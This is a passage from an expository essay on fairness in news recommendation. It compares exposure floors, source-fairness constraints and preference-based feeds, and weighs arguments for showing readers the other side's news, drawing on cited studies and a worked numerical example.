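The platform has to obey these limits while it is still learning what people like. Celis and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which each arm is an article and the reward is a click or some other sign of engagement. An ordinary bandit algorithm gradually moves all of a user's probability to the article that earns the most, and therefore to one side. Their faster algorithm, Constrained-ε-Greedy, repeats these steps instead:

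1. Average the rewards that each article has earned so far.
2. Find the mix of articles with the highest estimated reward among the mixes that obey the limits.
3. Usually draw the next article from that mix. Occasionally, and less often as time goes on, draw it from a fixed mix that also obeys the limits and gives every article a chance.
4. Record the user's reaction.

With a 25% floor, the algorithm ends up showing a user the best article from their own side 75% of the time and the best from the other side the remaining 25%. A cruder method that meets the floor with randomly chosen articles received clearly less reward in the experiments.

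One experiment used two groups of four invented articles, with average rewards of 0.28, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.82 in each group. Articles from the group that a user liked less earned 0.1 less. After 1,000 rounds, the algorithm's average reward was close to the best possible under the limits. It was lower than without limits by about 0.1 times the floor, so a 25% floor reduced it by about 0.025, or 3% of the highest average reward, 0.82.

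The loss was so small because the set-up made the two articles close in value. A quarter of the time, the user saw an article worth 0.72 instead of 0.82. The loss from a floor is roughly the floor multiplied by the difference in how much people like the two sides. In the running example that difference is 0.4, so the same 25% floor causes a loss of 0.1 out of 0.6, or 17%.

Another experiment used the reading histories of 21 people and 3,403 news articles in seven categories, such as science, sports and politics. It limited the "risk difference", the largest possible gap between two users in the share of a category that they see. Keeping this gap below 0.6 reduced revenue by about 8%. But the researchers only capped each category's share and set no minimum, so under a cap of 50%, someone could still see only science and business. The experiment therefore shows that some variety can be required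 with little loss of revenue, but it does not show the same for opposing views.

Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization*, used the method to build a prototype news search engine. It shows an ordinary personalized feed next to a balanced one, in which 20% to 80% of articles are liberal by default. If someone keeps clicking on liberal articles, the ordinary feed can become entirely liberal, while the balanced feed stops at 80%. Users can change the limits with sliders. Kapoor and colleagues leave open how to set the limits, and note that asking users may not always be feasible or desirable. One difficulty is that the people who most want a one-sided feed would presumably choose limits that allow it.

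### A floor that depends on what others see

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023), in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, object to fixed limits because somebody has to choose one for every kind of content. It's hard to say how much fashion everyone should see compared with world events, and there may be no point in showing people content that nobody wants. Their alternative ties each user's floor to the average:

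pᵢ(j) ≥ γ × p̄(j)

Here pᵢ(j) is the probability that user i sees content of type j, p̄(j) is the average of that probability over all users, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The platform can personalize without limit when γ is 0 and must give everyone the same mix when γ is 1. With two groups of equal size and γ at 0.5, the feed that maximizes engagement shows each group 25% of its articles from the other side, the same share as under a fixed 25% floor.

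The results differ when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose 80% of users belong to group A and 20% to group B, and everyone likes all of their own side's articles and none of the other side's. Borgs and colleagues first tried limiting how far any user's mix could be from the average mix. If the limit is 40 percentage points, the platform does best by showing A only source a and showing B half a and half b, so only the minority sees articles from the other side.

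Under the revised rule with γ at 0.5, group A sees source b 10% of the time and group B sees source a 40% of the time. This is better, but each member of B still sees four times as much of the other side's content as each member of A. In total, each group receives the same amount, 8 articles from the other side for every 100 users on the platform. As with the fair exposure constraint, whether the division looks equal depends on whether one counts totals or averages per person. A fixed floor of 25% would set the same minimum share of the other side's content for every user.

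Raising γ can make things worse for the minority. At γ = 0.7, the best mixed feed gets 77.6 likes per 100 users, while showing everyone source a gets 80, so the platform would drop source b. The rule permits this at every value of γ, because if nobody sees b, the average is zero and so is everyone's floor. The same feature that lets a platform drop content nobody wants also lets it drop content that only a minority wants. Borgs and colleagues' guarantee that both groups get a mixture covers values of γ up to 0.5.

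They also consider charging the platform for falling short of the floor instead of forbidding it to do so. In the running example, each additional percentage point of articles from the other side reduces likes by 0.004 per user. If the charge per percentage point is less than those likes are worth to the platform, it will pay the charge and keep the sorted feed. One version bases the charge on what users saw, so an auditor doesn't need to know the algorithm's probabilities.

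Borgs and colleagues estimated what users lose by computing the best recommendations from 58 people's film ratings under different values of γ. They describe the loss as minor. It was larger when the choice was between romance and thrillers than between horror and thrillers, which suggests it would be larger still for partisan news. At a γ of 0.5, two equal groups lose 17% of their likes in the running example, and 25% if people like only their own side's articles.

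### Counting people who see both sides

Garimella, Parotsidis and colleagues (2017), in *Balancing information exposure in social networks*, count people instead of articles. They imagine two opposing campaigns that spread as users repost messages to their followers. Each campaign already has some supporters who post for it. The platform can recruit k more users to start spreading one campaign or the other, and it chooses them to maximize

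Φ = the expected number of users who see both campaigns or neither.

Suppose that of 1,000 users, 100 see both campaigns, 200 see only the first, 100 see only the second and 600 see neither. Then Φ is 700. The platform then recruits someone whose posts carry the second campaign to 100 of the users who had seen only the first and 150 who had seen neither. The 100 become balanced, but the 150 become unbalanced, so Φ falls to 650.

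Because recruiting someone can do harm, the usual methods for planning viral marketing don't directly apply. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in reasonable time. Even deciding whether perfect balance is possible is NP-hard.

Garimella and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm always achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the best possible Φ. This guarantee is weak because users who see neither campaign count as balanced. In the example above, a platform that recruited nobody would still meet it, with a Φ of 700 out of a maximum of 1,000.

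The results in simulations were much better than the guarantee. The simulated campaigns ran on Twitter networks for six topics, including Brexit, abortion and fracking, with between 23,000 and 374,000 users each. The best method, Hedge, considers recruiting people for either campaign, but each step must be at least as good as recruiting the best single person for both. With 20 recruits, it left about half as many users unbalanced, on average, as recruiting the people with the most followers did. It left about a tenth as many when the simulation assumed that people pass on both campaigns' messages equally readily. Partisans seldom do that, so the smaller improvement is more relevant here.

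All four feeds in the running example have a Φ of zero, because each user sees exactly one article. The feeds differ over time. After ten days of the sorted feed, no user has seen both sides. If the platform instead makes a new draw from the even mix for each user every day, 99.8% of users have seen both sides after ten days. With a 25% floor and the same daily draws, 94% have.

These percentages are high because a single article is enough. Someone who sees nine articles from one side and one from the other counts as fully balanced. A platform that hid all political news would also get a perfect score. That score makes sense if the danger is hearing only one side, but not if the aim is to inform voters.

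### What a floor costs when people share

People also see what their friends pass on, which a platform can't fully control. Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, asked how much engagement a floor costs when sharing is taken into account. In their model, users see tweets retweeted by the people they follow, plus up to one tweet per step that the platform chooses for them. There are T types of tweet, and every user must see an average of at least δ (delta) tweets of every type per step, from either route. The share of engagement that the platform loses is at most

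Tδ(1 − α/β),

and never more than (T − 1)δ. Every user's average retweet probability across the types is at least α, and no user's retweet probability for any type is above β.

If retweets replace likes, the running example has T = 2, α = 0.4 and β = 0.6. With δ at 0.25, the bound is 2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.4/0.6), or 17%, the same as the loss without sharing. The proof shows that sharing can't raise the loss above the bound, even though an unpopular article shown at the start of a chain to meet the floor might lose the platform many later retweets. Part of the reason is that retweets already bring users some content of each type, so the platform has to supply only the rest.

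The researchers then estimated the actual loss on two Twitter networks from June 2016, one of 7,284 users discussing abortion and one of 3,975 users discussing gun control. They sorted tweets into four types for abortion and five for gun control, based on which hashtags tended to appear together.

| Engagement given up | Minimum per type, abortion | Minimum per type, gun control |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.025 |
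| 10% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

A minimum of 0.03 means about three tweets of each type for every hundred the platform picks. Showing all four types equally would guarantee 25, so the platform gives up 5% of engagement to guarantee 12% of an equal share. The losses are well below the worst case, which would be 9% for a minimum of 0.03. They still don't suggest that a substantial minimum would lose little engagement, though the requirement is strict because it has to hold for every user. The hashtag types also needn't correspond to opposing sides, so these figures can't be taken as the engagement lost by showing people their opponents' arguments.

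### Exposure owed to sources

All these rules protect the mix that readers see. Platforms may also owe something to the people whose work they rank. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of a website that ranks six software engineers for employers. Each applicant's relevance score is the share of employers who would find that applicant relevant. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so ranking by score puts all the men first.

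If the exposure at position j is 1/log(1 + j), a common assumption, the top applicant gets twice as much exposure as the third. Singh and Joachims write that the women get 30% less exposure than the men, but their formula gives about 45% less. Either way, the gap is far larger than the average relevance difference of 0.03.

The website could achieve parity of exposure (here, equal average exposure for the men and the women) by tossing a coin for each employer to decide which group to list first. By the same formula, this would lower the ranking's value to employers by only about half a percent. In general, the method lets the platform choose the probability that each item appears in each position. Exposure and value to users both depend linearly on these probabilities, so a linear program can find the probabilities that give users the most value while meeting the exposure constraint. The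 platform then converts them into a lottery over actual rankings.

Singh and Joachims distinguish fairness of exposure from diversity. A search engine diversifies its results to serve the person searching, who may not want ten versions of the same thing. Under fairness of exposure, the ranked items have their own claim to be seen, even when the user gains nothing from it.

De Pasquale and colleagues express the difference between the two kinds of claim in almost identical formulas. Let E(u, j) be the exposure of user u to content from source j. A rule for readers requires

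E(u, j) ≥ ε for every user u and every source j,

while a rule for sources requires only that the average of E(u, j) over all users be at least ε. The sorted feed gives each source half of all exposure, so it satisfies the rule for sources as fully as possible. It fails the rule for readers at any ε above zero, because for every user there is a source they never see.

They describe three things a platform might equalize between sources. **Exposure** is how much people see a source. **Impact** is how much they engage with it. **Opportunity** is exposure relative to relevance, so a source that more people would like is entitled to more exposure. In the running example, 40 of every 100 users would like source a and 40 would like source b, so equal exposure also means equal opportunity.

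| Feed | Share of exposure for a, b | Likes per 100 users for a, b | Equal exposure, impact and opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted feed | 50%, 50% | 30, 30 | Yes |
| Single-source feed | 100%, 0% | 40, 0 | No |
| Even mix | 50%, 50% | 20, 20 | Yes |
| One-sided mix | 75%, 25% | 35, 15 | No |

Both sources get more likes from the sorted feed than from the even mix, so a source has a reason to ask for mixing only if it wants to reach the other group. Singh and Joachims mention one such claim, that speakers should have fair access to willing listeners. Under the sorted feed, source a does not reach the 20% of group B who would like its article.

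### When one source has more supporters

Rules for sources do force some mixing when the groups differ in size. Suppose again that 80% of users belong to group A and 20% to group B, with the usual chances of 0.6 and 0.2. The sorted feed gives 80% of the exposure to source a. To equalize the sources' exposure while losing the fewest likes, the platform would show b to some of A's members and leave B's feed unchanged.

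| What the platform equalizes | Members of A who see b | Members of B who see a |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 19% | 0% |
| Exposure | 38% | 0% |
| Impact | 56% | 0% |

The order agrees with De Pasquale and colleagues' general observation that impact constraints tend to be the most demanding and opportunity constraints the least. Only the majority sees a mixture, the opposite of what happened under Borgs and colleagues' first rule. The minority still never sees the other side, because source b needs more readers and can find them only in group A, while source a already has more than enough.

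Equality between sources is only one possible target. Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation*, consider four, using films by women as an example. Women directed 10% of the films in the data and received 7% of users' interactions, but a standard recommender gave them about 5% of the exposure. A platform could aim to match women's share of the catalog, their share of all interactions, or their share of each user's own history, or it could split exposure equally between women and men. An equal split would raise their exposure about tenfold, while matching their share of the catalog would about double it.

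Marras and colleagues enforce the target within each user's list of ten recommendations. With two news sources and a target of half the exposure each, every reader would get an even mix, although the target is meant to be fair to the sources. If the target applied only to the average over all readers, it would allow the sorted feed. Using each user's own history as the target would preserve any imbalance in what that user already read.

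### Sources that leave

Readers have an indirect interest in fairness to sources, because creators whom nobody sees may stop producing. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 210 users and three creators, each of whom will probably leave if they reach much less than 10% of users. Creator 1 appeals to two groups of 100 users each, Creator 2 mainly to a group of 10, and Creator 3 to almost nobody. If everyone sees their favorite, Creator 2 reaches only 10 users and is likely to leave. If Creator 2 leaves, the small group's best remaining option has a relevance of 0.2, down from 0.9.

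A 10% exposure floor would give Creator 2 the 21 users needed, but it would also force the platform to show Creator 3 to 21 people. In the example, this lowers total relevance by 13%, mostly because of Creator 3. An opportunity floor that gets Creator 2 the same 21 users lowers it by about 3%, since it entitles Creator 3 to almost no exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that the exposure floor could still be right if Creator 3 were the only one to present some viewpoint.

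Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg found that fairness to items can leave users no worse off when their tastes are opposed, but they also warn that users whose tastes the platform has misjudged can lose the most from such fairness. Suppose a new user belongs to group A, but the platform doesn't know this and estimates a 0.4 chance that she will like either article. If source b needs more exposure, showing her its article seems to do her no harm, but her real chance of liking it is 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the other article.

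### Mixtures over time

A feed may also change what people like. De Pasquale and colleagues model a user's opinion as a number x between 0 and 1 that moves toward whatever the platform shows:

new x = (1 − α)x + αr,

where r is the stance of the content and α is its influence. A platform that maximizes engagement shows r = 1 to users above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.6 and 0.4 reach 0.86 and 0.14 after ten steps, and they continue toward the extremes.

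To counteract this, the platform can replace some recommendations with content of random stance. In simulations with 100 users over 30 steps, more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. But a modest amount doesn't bring the two sides very close. If a fifth of the content is random, users who stay above 0.5 are drawn toward an average of 0.9 instead of 1, and those below it toward 0.1 instead of 0.

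The simulation measures engagement as x × r, which fits interest in a topic better than support for one of two parties. A user at 0 agrees perfectly with content at 0, yet the formula gives an engagement of zero. On a partisan platform, half the readers would therefore show no engagement with their own side's news. In the model, people also always move toward what they see, and their friends have no influence. De Pasquale and colleagues note that a more varied feed may achieve little if users mostly talk to people who agree with them.

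The period over which a platform must meet a floor also matters. De Pasquale and colleagues favor cumulative targets, met over days or weeks, because what users want varies. A group of items can get much of its exposure on days when it is popular and need less on others. If a group falls behind schedule, the platform adds a bonus to its scores in proportion to the shortfall. This makes a floor easier to meet, but for political news it also lets the platform choose when to show the other side's articles. A platform with a yearly floor of 25% could show nobody those articles in the week before an election and make up for it in the summer.

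## What counts as a group's preference

If a feed can change what people like, it also changes the figures used to judge it. The running example fixes those figures at 0.6 for one's own side and 0.2 for the other. But people can want something in more than one sense. Imagine a Democrat who replies to conservative posts every night but says she doesn't want to see more of them. If a friend gave her a subscription to a good conservative magazine, she might look forward to it after a few months. She might also be better off with no politics before bed.

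Economists would call her replies a revealed preference and her answer to the question a stated preference. Her informed preference is what she would want after reading the magazine. Her interests are what is good for her, and she could be wrong about those even with plenty of experience. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) use a similar distinction from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, between what a person would desire if rational and informed, what is best for that person and what is morally right. They treat stated preferences as a stand-in for what users would choose after careful thought. That works only up to a point, because people can't think very carefully about a magazine they have never read.

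Most of these differences disappear in the fair exposure model. It assumes that users know their own tastes and click on an article only if it seems worth the time, never in order to argue.

### A preference that most members may not share

Schoeffer and colleagues express the premise that group A prefers source a as first-order stochastic dominance, which compares two whole distributions instead of two averages. Pick any number z and find the share of A's members whose chance of liking an article is z or lower. Source a dominates source b if this share is never higher for a than for b, and is lower for at least some z:

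F_a(z) ≤ F_b(z) for every z,

where F_a(z) is the share for source a and F_b(z) the share for source b. (Schoeffer and colleagues' own footnote requires a strict inequality at every z, but that can't hold at z = 1, where both shares are 100%.)

Suppose group A has five members:

| Member | Chance of liking a | Chance of liking b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
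| 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

If you sort each column from lowest to highest, every number for a is 0.05 above the matching number for b, so a dominates b, yet four of the five members prefer b. Dominance is based on the sorted columns, without regard to which member each number belongs to, so it can hold for a group even when most members have the opposite preference.

The weaker claim is enough for the model, because its results depend on how many people click. Under that claim, at least as many members of A reach any given cut-off for a as for b. But this comparison assumes the same cut-off for both sources, and the model allows the effort and value of reading to differ between them. If source a publishes long articles that only people with a chance of at least 0.5 click on, and b publishes short ones with a cut-off of 0.3, then two of the five people click on a and four click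 on b.

Partisan news is unlikely to be as odd as this table, but the running example leaves a similar gap. Group A's like rates of 0.6 for source a and 0.2 for source b could arise if 75% of its members are keen on a, 25% are keen on b, and only keen members ever click, each with a 0.8 chance of liking the article. Those rates are consistent with nobody in A preferring the other side, if everyone keen on b is also keen on a, and with 25% preferring it, if the members keen on b are exactly those who aren't keen on a.

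The premise may also fit one group better than another. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected posts from X users' chronological feeds, which come from accounts the users chose to follow. Conservative posts made up 5% of the political content in Democrats' feeds. They made up only 52% in the feeds of Republicans and independents, whom the researchers counted together. Including independents probably lowers that share considerably, but independents are also a problem for any two-group model because they have no obvious side. Kim and colleagues report that among 281 Americans aged 19 to 24 in a 2020 national survey, 40% identified as independent or other, about as many as identified as Democrats.

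### What the platform owes the exceptions

Suppose a quarter of each group prefers the other side's source. The sorted feed gives those people an article they never click on, so their chance of liking anything is 0, while everyone else's is 0.8. Both groups average 0.6, so the feed satisfies equal welfare and also passes a comparison of envy between groups. An audit of individuals would catch the problem, because a member of A who prefers b would want to swap feeds with a member of B.

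In the model, the platform gives some users a worse feed because it can't target individuals. A real platform has each user's history and could give everyone the article they prefer, which would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.8. Source a would then go to 75% of A and 25% of B. This looks like mixing and would even meet a 25% floor for each group, though nobody would see an article they like less.

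She is hard to find because her history may contain nothing but source a. So the platform has to ask her or show everyone some articles from the other side. In the model, a single article is enough, because keen members always click and the others never do. If one article in twenty came from the other side, people who prefer their own side would lose about 5% of their likes during the search. Finding members like her is a reason for a little mixing, separate from any concern about the health of democracy. The search also raises a privacy concern, because some people would rather put up with a worse feed than have a company work out their politics.

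### Replying to what you don't want to see

Knowing each user's history helps only if the history reflects what the user wants. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the ranked timeline during collection. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

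If engagement were a good guide to what people want, the ranked tweets should have scored clearly higher than tweets that were merely recent. These are the differences between the two timelines, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much the ratings vary):

| Rating by users | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
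| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterward | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political ones | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets chosen by the ranking less than those shown only because they were recent. Milli and colleagues took their evidence on engagement from Twitter's internal experiments, in which people with the ranked feed spent more time on the platform. The gap of 0.18 for political tweets is also modest, and many users will have been happy with the ones the ranking chose. Still, a system that learns from engagement seems to get users' preferences wrong on politics in particular.

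For politics, the premise that groups prefer their own side looks stronger when people state their preferences than when a platform infers them. Milli and colleagues reranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's stated preferences and kept the top ten. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

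This is not true of every kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Favoring one's own party may be a more deliberate choice than favoring one's own race or religion. Alternatively, the test may have been unfair to the other side, because engagement ranking had picked about half of the available tweets and polite ones from opponents may have been rare. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile, the stated-preference timeline no longer increased exposure to the user's own side.

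*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of X users' values that Stanford HAI reported on, found a similar gap in the fall of 2024. It used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with each user's own ranking of those values. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that users followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The correlation for promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

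Replies may explain this. Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. Replies, which X weighted far more heavily than likes, had correlations of only −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation with an experiment, and their engagement data came from only 149 people. But the pattern supports Schoeffer and colleagues' decision to count likes, because likes come closer to considered judgments than angry replies do, even if they aren't considered judgments themselves.

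The evidence is mixed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that the ranking boosted far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left users who followed them. The two findings are compatible because a post from an ally can still express values that the reader ranks low. The platform also changed considerably between the two studies.

### Asking better questions

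Kim and colleagues asked people to design a whole feed rather than judge one post at a time. The 20 participants were Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They designed the feed for an invented person, to make them less tempted to give respectable answers. They chose more reliable sources than an engagement-maximizing feed did, and found the result more satisfying. They cared about accuracy and diversity but balanced these against what the invented person would find relevant or fun. The study excluded people whose clicks matched their stated wishes, so it can't show how common a mismatch is. People may also choose a more reliable and diverse feed for somebody else than they would enjoy themselves.

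Even accurate statements of preference can produce a bad feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested an interview that helped people describe what they wanted to see. Nearly everyone added preferences and approved the resulting description, but participants did not prefer the feed built from it to a simpler baseline. The researchers attribute this to the interview identifying what people cared about but not how much. Someone can sincerely want news from both sides and also want to relax, and a platform that knows only those two facts can't tell how many political articles to show.

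### Tastes that the feed helped to form

John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. A platform could similarly let readers try a mixed feed for a month and then choose. Their choices would be better evidence than a survey about articles they have never seen. But a month of reading can change what people prefer as well as inform them.

Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this in an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Their views on some current issues also moved to the right, though their party loyalties didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had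 no comparable effect, because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who hadn't. Following an account is one of the most deliberate things a user does on X, and it is often the baseline for what users "really" want, as in Milli and colleagues' audit, but here the feed had already influenced whom people followed.

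Philosophers call a broader version of this problem adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Even if the fox no longer wants the grapes, it seems wrong to conclude that he loses nothing by going without them. Amartya Sen, writing about poverty, argued that people deprived for a long time may learn to want only what they can get. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in southern India who did not protest their lack of clean water until a government program encouraged them to see it as a wrong.

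Similarly, in news, members of group A who never see source b may come to think it has nothing for them. Suppose they begin with a 0.4 chance of liking b, and a year of the sorted feed reduces this to 0.2. A 25% floor would lower their chance of liking an article by 0.05 at the start, but by 0.1 a year later. The platform could then truthfully argue that mixing would lower this chance by twice as much as before, but only because it didn't mix earlier. Satisfying a taste is therefore weaker evidence of fairness if the feed being examined helped create that taste.

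Two recent models show how such a loop could work. They are simulations and proofs about invented users, not observations of real ones. In Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, a user's interests and an item's category have a match s between −1 and 1, and the chance that the user approves of the item is

(1 + s)^β / [(1 + s)^β + (1 − s)^β],

where β is the strength of confirmation bias (leaving out a term for users who approve or disapprove of everything). For a slight match of 0.2, the chance is 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3. Each approval moves the user's profile toward that category, which makes similar recommendations more likely. Under certain simplifying conditions, Tang and colleagues prove that recommendations become less varied over time. But the model uses one profile both for the user's tastes and for the platform's picture of them, so it can't distinguish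 a person whose interests have narrowed from one whom the platform has pigeonholed.

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 users who adjust their opinions toward posts they roughly agree with, ignore the rest and sometimes replace an account they disagree with with a recommended one. When the platform recommended posts close to each user's opinion, users separated into like-minded clusters before their opinions moved far apart. If something like this happens on real platforms, a researcher who measures preferences afterward will find two groups with opposed tastes and may assume that the feed was sorted in response to them. But the model can't establish that the recommendations caused the divide, because its users can't be influenced by views far from their own, and under every type of recommendation they ended up either polarized or in agreement.

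### Who gets to discount a preference?

A serious objection to all this is that it's disrespectful to discount adults' wants because of where they came from, since every taste comes from somewhere. People get their politics from parents, teachers and friends, and few would say that a churchgoer's preference for church is worth less because her mother took her. The philosopher Uma Narayan objected in 2002 to descriptions of women in traditional societies as dupes, arguing that many understand their situation well and are making the best bargain they can. A reader who sticks to one side's news may likewise know what the other side publishes and have decided it isn't worth her time.

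The idea is also easy to abuse. A government that disliked group B could claim that B's tastes were the product of manipulation and A's were authentic. Gauthier and colleagues' results would lend this claim some support, since X's algorithm led people to follow conservative accounts but not liberal ones. Nussbaum's example is persuasive because everyone needs clean water, whatever they say about it. News has no such independent standard, so nobody knows how many articles from the other party a person needs.

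Elster suggested that we can partly tell adaptation from learning by checking whether the old preference returns when the old options do. The X users who kept following their new accounts would count as having learned something by this test. But they may have kept following them only because unfollowing takes effort.

The objection seems right that platforms shouldn't override people's preferences, but wrong about how to measure fairness. A platform can give a reader the one-sided news she asks for without citing her satisfaction as proof that it treated her fairly. The origin of a preference matters most when the platform that formed it also uses it to defend itself, which is not true of parents or churches. The least presumptuous response is to make a wider range of content easy to see and let people choose.

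### Which criteria depend on the reading

Suppose members of group B argue with source a so often that they have a 0.7 chance of engaging with its articles, compared with 0.6 for articles from their own source, b. Their chance of endorsing an article is still 0.2 for a and 0.6 for b. For group A, the chances of engagement and endorsement are both 0.6 for a and 0.2 for b.

| Feed | Equal welfare, by endorsement | Equal welfare, by engagement | Envy-freeness, by endorsement | Envy-freeness, by engagement |
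|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted feed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Single-source feed | Fails (B gets less) | Fails (B gets more) | Passes | Passes |
| Even mix | Passes | Fails (B gets more) | Passes | Passes |
| One-sided mix | Fails (B gets less) | Fails (B gets more) | Passes | Fails |

Equal welfare is the most sensitive criterion, because any change in the figures can change the result. When preference is measured by engagement, the single-source feed appears to favor B, the group it serves worst. Envy-freeness depends only on the order of each group's preferences, but reversing that order also reverses some of the results, and B appears to envy A for a feed full of articles that B strongly dislikes. A platform that maximized engagement would show everyone source a, while one that maximized endorsement would choose the sorted feed.

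The fair exposure constraint falls in between because it counts likes, so the extra replies wouldn't affect it, but a change in what people like would. Demographic parity and a fixed floor on each source give the same result under every interpretation of preference, since neither uses preferences. This makes a floor easy to audit, but whether 25% is a reasonable amount to ask of readers still depends on how much they dislike the other side's articles and whether reading them does any good.

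## Whether people should be shown content they like less

In the running example, a 25% floor lowers everyone's chance of liking their article from 0.6 to 0.5, so whoever imposes the floor should give readers a reason. Schoeffer and colleagues quote researchers who think that tools for reading more diverse news would make "users, and society, better off". That phrase combines two arguments, that a mixed feed is good for the person who reads it and that it is good for everyone affected by how that person votes.

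### Good for the reader

The argument about readers goes roughly like this:

1. A feed that follows people's preferences shows them mostly one side.
2. Reading the other side's news would do them good, for instance by correcting a mistake or showing them why their opponents think as they do.
3. Left to themselves, they wouldn't read enough of it.
4. The good outweighs the enjoyment they give up.
5. A platform, or a government that regulates it, may therefore mix their feeds.

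Premise 1 is true of many people, though less true than talk of echo chambers implies. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult US Facebook users in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from ones on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. It is also unclear how much recommendation systems contribute to this. Wang and colleagues note that reviews of the research found that these systems narrow what people see in some cases and preserve diversity in others.

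John Stuart Mill gave the classic defense of premise 2 in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that someone who knows only their own side of a case "knows little of that", because they can't say why the other side is wrong. Mill also thought people should hear the other side's arguments from someone who believes them, since opponents' summaries tend to leave out what makes the arguments persuasive. Most of what people learn about the other party from their own side's news doesn't meet that standard.

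But Mill also opposed paternalism, and the same book argues that a person's own good is not enough to justify forcing them to do something. If a reader would rather spend her time on local politics, it's hard to see what entitles a platform to overrule her.

Defenders of mixing can reply that a platform has to put something at the top of the feed, so it influences what a reader sees whatever it does. If it mixes by default and lets her switch the mixing off, it has forced nothing on her. That seems right, but it justifies only a default, not a floor she can't remove. Some readers would choose a firm floor for themselves, as people put an alarm clock across the bedroom, and offering them one isn't paternalistic.

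Premise 2 also depends on the other side's articles being worth reading. Suppose source a reports that a vaccine is safe and source b reports that it contains microchips. A reader who sees an even mix is worse informed than one who sees only articles from a. Journalists use the term "false balance" for giving two positions equal space when the evidence clearly favors one.

A platform could exclude misinformation and require a mixture only of what remains, but somebody would have to decide what counts as misinformation. If one side's sources publish more falsehoods, the exclusions will fall mostly on that side, and its supporters will have reason to suspect the rule of bias even if every decision was correct. Using experts' ratings of outlets' reliability, instead of judging single articles, would require far fewer decisions, though somebody would still have to choose the experts.

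### Good for everyone else

The argument about citizens has different premises:

1. Voters decide together how everyone is governed, so each person has an interest in what the others know and how they regard their opponents.
2. People who see only one side's news are more likely to misjudge or hate the other side.
3. One vote almost never decides an election, so a single reader gains very little by reading more widely, and too few people will do it.
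4. If everyone's feed were mixed, the benefit to all would exceed the enjoyment lost.
5. A rule that applies to everyone can therefore leave everyone better off, even by their own standards.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, and each user loses 0.1 under a 25% floor, as in the running example. Each person who reads a mixed feed also makes politics slightly less bitter, which is worth 0.0002 to every user. Someone who chooses a mixed feed on her own loses 0.1 and gains 0.0002, so she has no reason to do it. If everyone reads a mixed feed, each person still loses 0.1 but gains 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2.

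This avoids the charge of paternalism. A town that bans dumping rubbish in the river does so to stop people from harming one another, not to tell them what is good for them, and most of them want the ban.

Premise 4 is the weak point. If the benefit were worth 0.0001 instead of 0.0002, the gain would exactly cancel the loss. If reading the other side's posts made people angrier, everyone would be worse off both from the anger and from seeing content they like less. The people who see content they like less should also be among those who benefit. In one of the earlier cases, a platform under the fair exposure constraint mixed only the feed of the group that minded it most, so the other group would get calmer politics without any change to its own feed.

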